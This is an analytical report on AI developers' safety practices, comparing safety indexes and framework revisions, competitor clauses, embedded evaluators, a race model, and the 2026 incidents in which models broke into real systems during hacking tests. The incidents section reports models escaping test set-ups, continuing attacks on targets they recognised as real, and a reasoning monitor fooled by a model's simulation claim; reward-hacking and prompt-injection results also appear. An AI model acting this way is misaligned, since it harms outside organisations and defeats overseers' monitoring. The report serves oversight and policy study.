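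The people behind the index also have strong public positions. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, as does a group founded by one reviewer, Sneha Revanur. Cumming reports that another reviewer, Stuart Russell, wants companies to prove that the annual risk of losing control of their systems is below one in a hundred million. No company is close to proving this.

Strict reviewers lower every company's grade but don't necessarily change the ranking, so the ranking is more reliable than the judgement that no company deserves better than a C+. The choice of indicators can still affect the ranking. For example, reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing a Californian safety bill, but a company may have sound objections to a particular bill.

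### Comparing the two rankings

Only five companies appear in both comparisons.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall score | Stelling and colleagues, framework score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% |

The two rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs of developers. They disagree only about Google DeepMind and Meta, whose framework scores are a point apart. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework had firmer commitments on working out how a model could cause harm and on monitoring it after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording. The index also gives credit for research and testing, and Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta in all six of its domains, so it evidently does some things that a study of its framework alone would miss.

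The two sources are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. SaferAI supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the index's safety frameworks domain, although the institute's reviewers did their own grading. Dropping that domain would leave the order of the five companies unchanged, but both comparisons rely heavily on what companies publish, so they may share a bias towards companies that publish a lot. Together, they support the conclusion that Anthropic and OpenAI have more extensive documented safety practice than Meta and xAI, but they don't establish that Anthropic's or OpenAI's products cause less harm.

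Ranking developers by outcomes gives a different order. Z.ai and Alibaba have no framework, yet both got a C- for current harms, while Meta got a D-. Meta's grade was lower partly because a jury found against it over children's safety, and a company with billions of users has more chances to cause recorded harm.

Tests of how models behave avoid that problem because every model faces the same tasks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes results that the start-up Gray Swan published in December 2026. One test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without actually doing the task. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for two Anthropic models, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

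Google DeepMind came first on a different test, of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time, with Anthropic's models close behind. A single safety grade for Google DeepMind would hide the contrast between its two results. The results are for different models, so the contrast may reflect differences between the models as much as between the hazards.

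## Finding what produces the gap in safety practice

Stelling and colleagues call a gap in safety practice an *adoption problem* when mature practices exist but developers don't use them, and an *innovation problem* when no mature practice exists yet. An official can press a developer to adopt a practice that already works elsewhere, but pressing it to adopt one that nobody has invented would probably produce only paperwork.

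### Unused practices and missing ones

Comparing the peer ceiling with the median score suggests how much of the shortfall in each area a developer could close by copying its peers. On risk governance, the ceiling is 75 per cent and the median is 20, so a developer with the median score could gain 55 of its 80 missing points, or 69 per cent, by adopting its peers' best commitments. On risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is 39 per cent and the median is 17, so it could gain only 22 of its 83 missing points, or 27 per cent, and no developer has earned the other 61.

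AI developers could adopt risk officers, internal audit and board committees from other industries, where they are long established. But of the 12 companies assessed, only Anthropic describes an executive risk officer in any detail. Seven frameworks contain nothing on internal audit. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver score 90 per cent for board oversight, while nine companies score 10 per cent or less.

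Quantified risk tolerances are on the innovation side. A complete one would combine a severity with a probability, such as less than a 1 per cent chance a year of more than $500 million in damage. xAI and OpenAI give only the severity. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI's is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Safeguards against losing control of a model are even less developed, with a median score of 6 per cent. OpenAI scores highest, at 30 per cent, mostly for listing properties that a safe model would have. Google DeepMind describes its approach as active research.

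However, a low ceiling doesn't prove that a method is missing, because the ceiling is also low when a method exists but no developer wants to use it. All 12 companies score zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, although such a promise requires no new science. None scores above 10 per cent on looking for kinds of risk it has not already listed, even though researchers have published methods for doing this. An early version of OpenAI's framework assigned a dedicated group of staff to this work, but OpenAI later left that out.

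A high ceiling can also mislead, because a practice that suits a bank may not suit an AI developer. Amazon and Microsoft have long experience of corporate governance but score only 21 and 25 per cent on governance, well below Anthropic's 49. They may not have written their existing arrangements into their AI frameworks, or AI may need different arrangements. Asking whether a working method exists somewhere is therefore safer than relying on the ceiling. By that test, most of the governance gap is still an adoption problem, and part of what looks like an innovation problem is also one of adoption.

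### Why developers leave known practices unused

Cost does not appear to be the main obstacle to good governance. Google and Meta could afford a risk committee, yet Google DeepMind scores 12 per cent on governance and Meta 15, while G42 scores 38. The legal risk of making firm promises may deter developers more. California's SB-53, a law on large AI developers, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will". This would weaken developers' written commitments even if their practices stayed the same.

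A shortage of staff would show in posts that developers can't fill or audits that they can't find anyone to carry out. There is some evidence that outside evaluators are scarce. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. But evaluators are also short of time, which developers control. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, got four working days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, while a voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that at least 20 are often necessary. A shortage of specialists also wouldn't stop a company from setting up a board committee.

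Ignorance was the main problem in the Indian textile mills, where owners changed their methods once consultants had explained better ones. Something similar may have happened at G42, which came third on framework scores after SaferAI helped to write its framework. But this is one company with no comparison group, and SaferAI also did the scoring. Large developers probably know the options, because they can read one another's frameworks. Stelling and colleagues have also published suggestions for each company on every criterion. If a company's scores rise on the criteria where it received a specific suggestion it had not considered, ignorance was part of the cause of the gap.

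Some developers disagree about the risk itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the severe risks that frameworks cover and sometimes dismiss them. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said it sees a different danger in a few companies deciding privately what is safe for everyone. Cohere leaves self-replicating AI out of its framework because it considers the research on such threats immature. These may be honest positions in an unsettled dispute, which would fit the view that differences among developers are a useful search. They would be more convincing if the companies published tests to support them. Developers that believe in the risk don't always act on it either. xAI warns in its framework that AI without safeguards could help people make weapons, but the institute found no evidence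 that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

A developer with a weaker model may have less to guard against. If that explains its limited safety practice, it should add safeguards as its models improve. This could explain Mistral's practice, since its models are well behind the frontier. It doesn't explain Z.ai's, because GLM-5.1 has about the same ECI score as GPT-5, and OpenAI already had a framework when it released GPT-5. It also doesn't explain xAI's. Grok 4 was about level with OpenAI's o3 in July 2025, but xAI's framework from the following month scored 5 per cent on risk treatment, the lowest of the 12.

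Fear of losing ground to rivals has the most direct evidence, because developers put it in writing. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having an option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all of them attached similar conditions, requiring several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. A company that values caution but doesn't want to fall behind by stopping alone would set such a condition, but so would one that expects it never to be met. The terms of the developers' safety frameworks are better evidence, since they govern what a developer does when its rivals have not stopped.

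### Competitor clauses

A *competitor clause* lets a developer lower its safeguards, or judge its risk, based on what rivals do. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

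Meta's framework, published in February 2025, includes a comparison with other developers' models in its danger threshold. A model reaches the threshold only if it "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario", such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected company network. If a rival's model can already do this, Meta's model doesn't reach the threshold.

Google DeepMind measures its models against those that are "widely available". Stelling and colleagues read version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, as also letting it defend a release by pointing to "marginal risk increases relative to competitors". They found no such provision in version 2.0.

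One developer's weaker standard can lower another's through these clauses, even if neither means to copy the other. Suppose five developers have good safeguards, and then one drops them, which creates a 2 per cent chance a year of a serious attack. Each further unprotected model would add only 0.2 percentage points, since attackers already have one to use. Each of the other four developers can argue that it should be free to follow because it would add so little risk. If they all follow, the risk rises to 2 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.8 per cent.

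Each of the four added little, and restoring its own safeguards would remove only 0.2 points. If the unprotected model that started the process was open, even its developer can't reverse the damage, because people will already have downloaded it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends some flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could penalise careful developers. A developer that keeps its safeguards may lose customers to competitors that release with weaker ones. In the example, it would give up those customers to reduce the risk by 0.2 points. The argument is good once an equally dangerous model is freely available, but weaker when only one or two rivals are close, because a developer's decision to hold back then makes more difference. The developer that wants to release also decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are good enough.

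### Whether the revisions look like learning

A developer can reasonably loosen a promise if experience shows that it was badly designed. A developer that had learned something should be able to explain what it learned, and would probably tighten some terms as well as loosen others. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's August 2025 framework with its February draft, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework with version 2.0.

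| Developer | Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to have it done | No commitment, though outside testers "may" receive unredacted documents |
| xAI | Telling law enforcement | Immediately | "May notify" |
| Google DeepMind | Updating the safety argument for a model | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
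| Google DeepMind | Threshold for speeding up AI research | Substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |

xAI's draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version lacks. Grok 4, released between the two versions, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. xAI had every right to change a draft, and it may have had technical reasons to think the thresholds were wrong. But it gave no clear public justification, and removing a threshold weeks after a model has passed it looks more like convenience than learning.

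Google DeepMind's record is more mixed. The Future of Life Institute credits it with extending its framework to manipulation, to models that pursue unintended goals, and to models used only inside the company. A developer that was learning about new risks would make these additions. But Google DeepMind also stopped naming the councils that review its decisions, which is harder to explain as a result of learning. It may have had a good reason for each change, but it didn't publish a log of changes and reasons that would let outsiders check.

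Anthropic made a bigger change and explained it at length. In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy also included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer commits the company to pausing unilaterally. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute described the replacement as a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors.

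Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the new version that more than two years of using the policy had taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Some of the revision looks like improvement. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a roadmap of safety goals and for risk reports with external review. Two months later, in version 3.2, Anthropic strengthened the role of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The trust can now request external review of a risk report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

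Publishing the reasons for a revision makes it easier to judge, but those reasons may concern competition more than safety. Others can learn from a developer's discovery that a safeguard fails. But a developer that finds it too expensive to keep a promise alone has learned about its incentives, not about how to make a model safe. Making a pause depend on competitors is a response to incentives. The change was also smaller than it seemed, because version 2.2 already had a competitor clause, which the summary of the promise left out.

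### The retreat from pause pledges

According to the Future of Life Institute, four leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also report that Google DeepMind loosened its terms and that Anthropic dropped its pledge, but this is not independent confirmation, because the institute used SaferAI's evidence when it assessed frameworks.

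One of the institute's reviewers argued that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates don't support the idea that Anthropic started the trend. Google DeepMind published its version 3.0 five months before Anthropic's, and OpenAI's framework had a competitor clause before Anthropic dropped its pledge. The four developers may have been responding separately to the same competition. Anthropic's change could still matter, because rivals can no longer point to a leading company that has promised to stop alone. Anthropic kept its appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

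### The spread of embedded evaluators

A more demanding practice spread in the autumn of 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

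Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm that already had a business partnership with it. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, which will publish its results. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that needing access to their models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

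OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives their tasks and some of their terms, which come from that announcement, Mowshowitz, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
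| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by examining the inside of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities, but within a narrower scope than it had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site; OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers in advance |

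Few employees work under such restrictions. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that the company expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

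The terms for publication are stronger in some respects. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz reasonably concludes that the programme is welcome but doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

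Copying was probably not the only reason OpenAI acted. In late September, it joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI) in signing a White House accord that includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cited the accord when it announced the assessments. OpenAI was also under public pressure over the break-in at Hugging Face. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have made the same promise but have not pledged employee-like access. If they bring in evaluators on terms as broad as Anthropic's, that would be better evidence of diffusion than OpenAI's narrower programme.

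Developers may have copied this practice while retreating from pauses because it puts less at risk. An evaluator inside the company can embarrass it but needn't delay a release, whereas a developer that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the evaluators haven't yet shown what they can achieve. The reports were still to come when OpenAI announced the programme, and Apollo's four months will run until about March 2027 if it started on time.

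## Whether selection and trial and error can improve safety

Differences in safety practice could make AI safer over time in two ways. Careful developers could win business from careless ones, or developers could discover which safeguards work best and copy them. Competition favours careful developers only if carelessness costs a developer money, and copying helps only if developers can tell which safeguards are better.

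### Whether the market rewards care

Carelessness costs a developer money if buyers leave, insurers raise their prices, courts award damages or employees quit, but that cost can be much smaller than the harm. As an invented example, suppose better safeguards would cost a developer $100 million a year and cut its yearly chance of a serious failure from 9 to 1 per cent. That reduction would save the developer more than the safeguards cost only if a failure cost it more than $1.25 billion. If a failure does $5 billion of harm and courts make the developer pay $1 billion of it, the developer saves $20 million a year on average by going without the safeguards, although they would prevent $400 million of expected harm a year.

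Courts may close part of this difference. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI and Google face a growing number of wrongful-death suits, which allege that their chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before users' suicides. A saved conversation can link such a death to one company's product. It would be much harder to prove whose model had helped someone build a weapon, especially if the model was open and its developer had no records of its use. Lawsuits therefore probably make developers more careful about harm to identifiable users than about rarer and larger disasters.

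Buyers and governments don't always reward caution either. Anthropic, the company with the highest safety score, lost its Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, although the model had safeguards. Anthropic's reputation may have won it more business than it lost, but direct evidence is scarce. When developers have retreated from the frontier, as Amazon did for a time, the known reason was that their models were weak, not that they were unsafe.

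### A race that punishes caution

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest in which caution lowers a team's chance of winning. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

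A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by at most 1, which can be enough to overtake a rival when µ is 0.5 but rarely is when µ is 10.

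The trade between speed and safety is easiest to see when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so the gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety where the gain equals the cost, at

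s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. More teams make the contest more dangerous because each is less likely to win. A team bears the cost of its own recklessness only when it wins, while the gain from cutting a corner stays the same.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
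|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capability makes the contest riskier because a leader with a close competitor cuts safety to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent risk of disaster. This result suggests that public capability rankings could do some harm. It is not an argument against publishing the results of safety research, because it concerns information about capability.

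Adding teams can lower the risk. With e = 0.5, µ = 5 and each team knowing only its own capability, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams to reduce the danger. A merger would also reduce the number of independent attempts to find better safeguards, but their model leaves out that loss because every team has the same precautions available and decides only how many to take. The contest also happens once and has one winner, so nobody learns from a failure, and no customer or court can punish one. Armstrong and colleagues mention possible refinements to the model, such as uncertain information and different levels of enmity between different teams.

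The model is too optimistic in assuming that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking and count a disaster as a total loss to themselves. When a real developer causes a disaster, much of the harm may fall on other people. The percentages are not estimates for real companies. The model's main contribution is to show that competition can weaken precautions even among teams that all want to avoid a disaster.

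### Safety scores and capability scores

The most careful developers do not trail in capability, though they might be expected to if caution held developers back as strongly as it does in the race model. The next table compares each company's safety score from the Future of Life Institute with its best score in Epoch AI's table of May 2026, using Grok 4 for xAI and V3.2 for DeepSeek.

| Company | Safety score | Rank | ECI | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
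|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1 | 156.2 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2 | 159.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 3 | 156.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4 | 155.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 5 | 149.9 | 6 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 6 | 150.2 | 5 | 1 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 7 | 147.4 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | 146.5 | 8 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, is

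1 − (6 × 8) / (8 × (8² − 1)) = 1 − 48/504 = 0.90

Adding Mistral in last place on both measures would raise it to 0.93.

The correlation is provisional because xAI and DeepSeek had newer models than the ones in the table. If a newer Grok ranked fourth in capability, the correlation would fall to 0.76. Among the six companies with March 2026 Arena ratings given earlier, the correlation is 0.6, mostly because xAI ranked second in those ratings. The relationship is positive in each case, but eight companies are too few to estimate its strength precisely.

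A high correlation doesn't show that safety makes developers successful. Companies with more money can afford more chips and more safety researchers. Capability may also lead to safety work, since a developer with a stronger model has more dangers to guard against and more people watching it. Part of the correlation may come from the index itself, because it gives credit for publishing and the leading American companies publish more.

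Meta rose in the safety ranking in the same half-year that Muse Spark brought it back near the frontier, and xAI fell in the ranking while its models dropped further behind. Money or management could have caused both changes at each company, so these cases don't show whether selection favors safer developers. A test of selection would check whether developers with better safety practice later grew faster than equally capable and equally rich rivals. The correlation between safety and capability does count against the most pessimistic view, that careful developers inevitably stop being competitive.

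### What variety costs and what it can gain

If the market does little to favour careful developers, variety in safety practice is worthwhile only if what developers learn from it outweighs its drawbacks. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose five developers all use the same safety practice, and each has a 4 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year. The expected number of failures is 5 × 0.04 = 0.20 a year, or one every five years.

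If each developer instead chooses its own practice, with yearly chances of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 per cent, the expected number rises to 0.25 a year, because the average practice is a little worse than the common one. But one developer has found a practice that is four times as safe as the common one. If all five adopt it, the expected number falls to 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 a year.

Let φ be the share of the distance from 0.25 to 0.05 that the developers close. Variety then leads to 0.25 − 0.20φ failures a year, which is below 0.20 only if φ is above 0.05/0.20, or a quarter. If all five copied the practice with the 3 per cent rate, they would close half the distance and still do better than under the common practice. If they copied the one with the 5 per cent rate, they would gain nothing.

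Learning also takes time. Suppose all five developers adopt the best practice after L years. Until then, variety causes 0.05 extra failures a year, or 0.05L in total. Afterwards it prevents 0.15 failures a year, so it takes another 0.05L/0.15 = L/3 years to offset the extra failures. Variety therefore breaks even L + L/3 = 4L/3 years from the start, or after eight years if adoption takes six.

The break-even point depends on how the practice spreads. Variety would break even after L/2 years if developers closed the distance steadily over the L years, but after 2L years if they waited L years and then closed only half of it. The example also assumes that the common practice never improves. Variety would compare less favorably with a common practice that the industry regularly revised.

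### When one failure is irreversible

Adding up failures makes sense when society can recover from each of them. Suppose instead that a single failure would do irreversible harm, that the developers' failures are independent, and that adopting the best practice takes six years, as before. The chance that all five developers get through a year without a failure is 82 per cent (0.96⁵) under the common practice and 77 per cent (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.93 × 0.91) under the varied practices.

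Over six years, those chances shrink to 29 per cent under the common practice and 21 per cent with variety. After that, the developers that began with variety have a 95 per cent chance of getting through each further year, provided the irreversible failure has not already happened. Measured by the expected number of years completed before that failure, variety overtakes the common practice only in year 16, whereas it broke even in year 8 when failures were recoverable. In about four cases out of five, the failure comes before variety's better safeguards can help.

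Both policies are very dangerous in this example, since even the common practice is more likely than not to lead to irreversible harm within six years. Reducing every developer's risk would matter more than choosing between the two policies. Trial and error is suited to mistakes that people can survive and study.

### Failures too rare to learn from

The example also assumes that developers can recognise the best practice. With failures this rare, their safety records would hardly help them do so. After five years, the developer with the 1 per cent practice has a 95 per cent chance of a clean record, but the one with the 9 per cent practice still has a 62 per cent chance. There is a 27 per cent chance that none of the five has failed.

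The next table shows how long one developer must go without a failure before its record rules out a given failure rate. The record rules out a rate if a developer with that rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of going that long without a failure.

| Yearly chance of failure | Years without a failure needed to rule it out |
|---|---|
| 9% | 32 |
| 7% | 42 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 3% | 99 |

No AI developer keeps the same models and safeguards for even two years, let alone 32. If learning took 32 years, variety would need about 43 years to break even, by the formula 4L/3.

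Developers could assess a practice more quickly if they all used it. Five developers would gather five years of experience with it every year, and they could rule out a 9 per cent failure rate in under seven years if their failures were independent. However, they would learn nothing about the alternatives.

Developers can learn faster from near misses, mistakes that could have led to a serious failure but did not, than from failures. If there are 100 near misses for every failure, the developer with the best practice has about one near miss a year and the developer with the worst has about nine. The chance that the worst developer has more near misses than the best in a single year is then above 99 per cent.

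Comparing developers' safety by their near misses works only if near misses rise and fall with the real danger and every developer looks for them equally hard. If some search harder than others, a developer that searches its records thoroughly will look more dangerous than one that doesn't. Evaluators can repeat tests thousands of times, but the results help only if models behave in tests as they do elsewhere.

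### Shared methods fail together

The strongest argument for variety is that if every developer relies on the same method, one flaw in it can make them all fail at once. This holds even if nobody finds the best practice. At the common practice's 4 per cent failure rate, the chance that all five developers fail in the same year is 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million, if they fail independently. If every failure comes from a flaw they share, the chance is 4 per cent, or one in 25.

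The expected number of failures is 0.20 a year whether the five methods fail independently or share a flaw completely. The chance of at least one failure in a given year is 18 per cent if they fail independently and only 4 per cent if they share the flaw, but in the shared case all five would fail together. Variety is therefore most useful where society can cope with one failure but not with several at once, as when attackers find a way past one company's filters and customers can switch to another company. Where a single failure would be irreversible, using five independent methods with the same average risk makes that failure more likely, because there are more ways for it to happen.

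### The testing incidents of 2026

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking abilities. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, which runs such tests for AI developers, described these breaches as one issue. The four developers also say that the breaches all happened in Irregular's tests, but their accounts show that other incidents that year had different causes.

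| Test | Whose models | Who ran it | How they reached the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises, from January 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google | Irregular | By mistake, through a faulty set-up |
| Attacks on simulated networks, July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | On purpose, but without clear limits on its use |
| The test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | They got out of a set-up without direct access |

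Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that all three incidents happened in Irregular's environment, which had internet access although the models were told in their instructions that it had none. OpenAI (2026) gives the same explanation for its case. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta also blamed a faulty set-up at Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed its incidents happened in a test that Irregular ran.

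The accounts differ on how narrow the fault was. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single test scenario, in which the name of a made-up company matched a real internet address. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a similar coincidence of names. But Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios. All three involved unintended internet access, so the shared fault was probably broader than one badly chosen name. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not state the total number of incidents.

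The UK AI Security Institute's test was a separate case, in which OpenAI says the institute identified 19 events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving another laboratory's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took part and that the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The Hugging Face incident had yet another cause, since OpenAI (2026) says the test gave its models no direct internet access. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* also distinguishes between a contractor's faulty set-up and an escape from OpenAI's own test.

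In Irregular's tests, one contractor's mistake exposed outsiders to the models of four competing developers. Separate contractors would have been unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. However, this shared failure came from a common supplier rather than a common safety rule, and companies can share either one without the other.

Variety in test set-ups also offered less protection than the argument suggests. Within a few months, three different set-ups run by three organisations all let models reach real systems. OpenAI attributes the two outside incidents partly to the models' abilities growing faster than the tests' controls. If so, the incidents shared a cause that no choice of contractor would have removed. Haste may be another shared cause. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests before a release, which fits the race model's account of how competition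 affects safety.

One advantage of sharing a contractor was that news spread quickly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, which led Anthropic to begin searching its own test records two days later. Anthropic found its first three incidents by 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's tests had the same fault. The public waited longer, because Google did not confirm its incidents until 18 September.

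Irregular doesn't seem to have lost its best-known customers over the fault. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents, both said they looked forward to continuing the partnership. They may have good reason, since a contractor that has just found and fixed a serious mistake may be safer than a new one. But this is another case in which a safety failure did not quickly drive the firm responsible out of business.

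### Learning from near misses

Anthropic's search shows how hard near misses are to count. It examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. The two affected organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic later found that its search had missed a set of records, including a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A developer that had stopped after the first search, or never searched at all, would have looked safer.

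These incidents could have allowed a useful comparison between developers, because models from four of them met a similar fault. In The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, a Google security executive says that Gemini stopped its attacks by itself in all three cases. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on, Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped when it realised its mistake. But these accounts don't show which developer's models behave best, because they don't include comparable numbers of test runs and incidents for all four.

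Developers' early accounts of incidents can also be too favourable to their models. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When Anthropic re-ran the research model from points in the same record, the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Google says its incidents did not involve misaligned behaviour. That may be right, but Anthropic's experience is a reason to wait for a closer examination.

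Anthropic had found no sign of behaviour this serious in its checks before release, so it built new tests that recreate parts of the incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A few dozen trials can reveal a difference that large, but it might take decades to show up in real failures. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting how they would behave on a real network.

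Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. Its filters against hacking would have blocked all three, and a separate filter on dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A single developer can therefore get some of the protection of variety by combining safeguards that fail in different ways, even if every other developer uses the same combination.

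## Spreading knowledge while leaving practice free

What Anthropic learned from its own incidents can make other developers safer only if those developers get enough detail to check for the same faults. If a developer lags because it lacks that kind of information, a government or an industry body can supply it and leave the developer to decide what to do, which allows different methods to survive. Sharing information helps much less when a developer already knows about a safeguard and doesn't want to pay for it.

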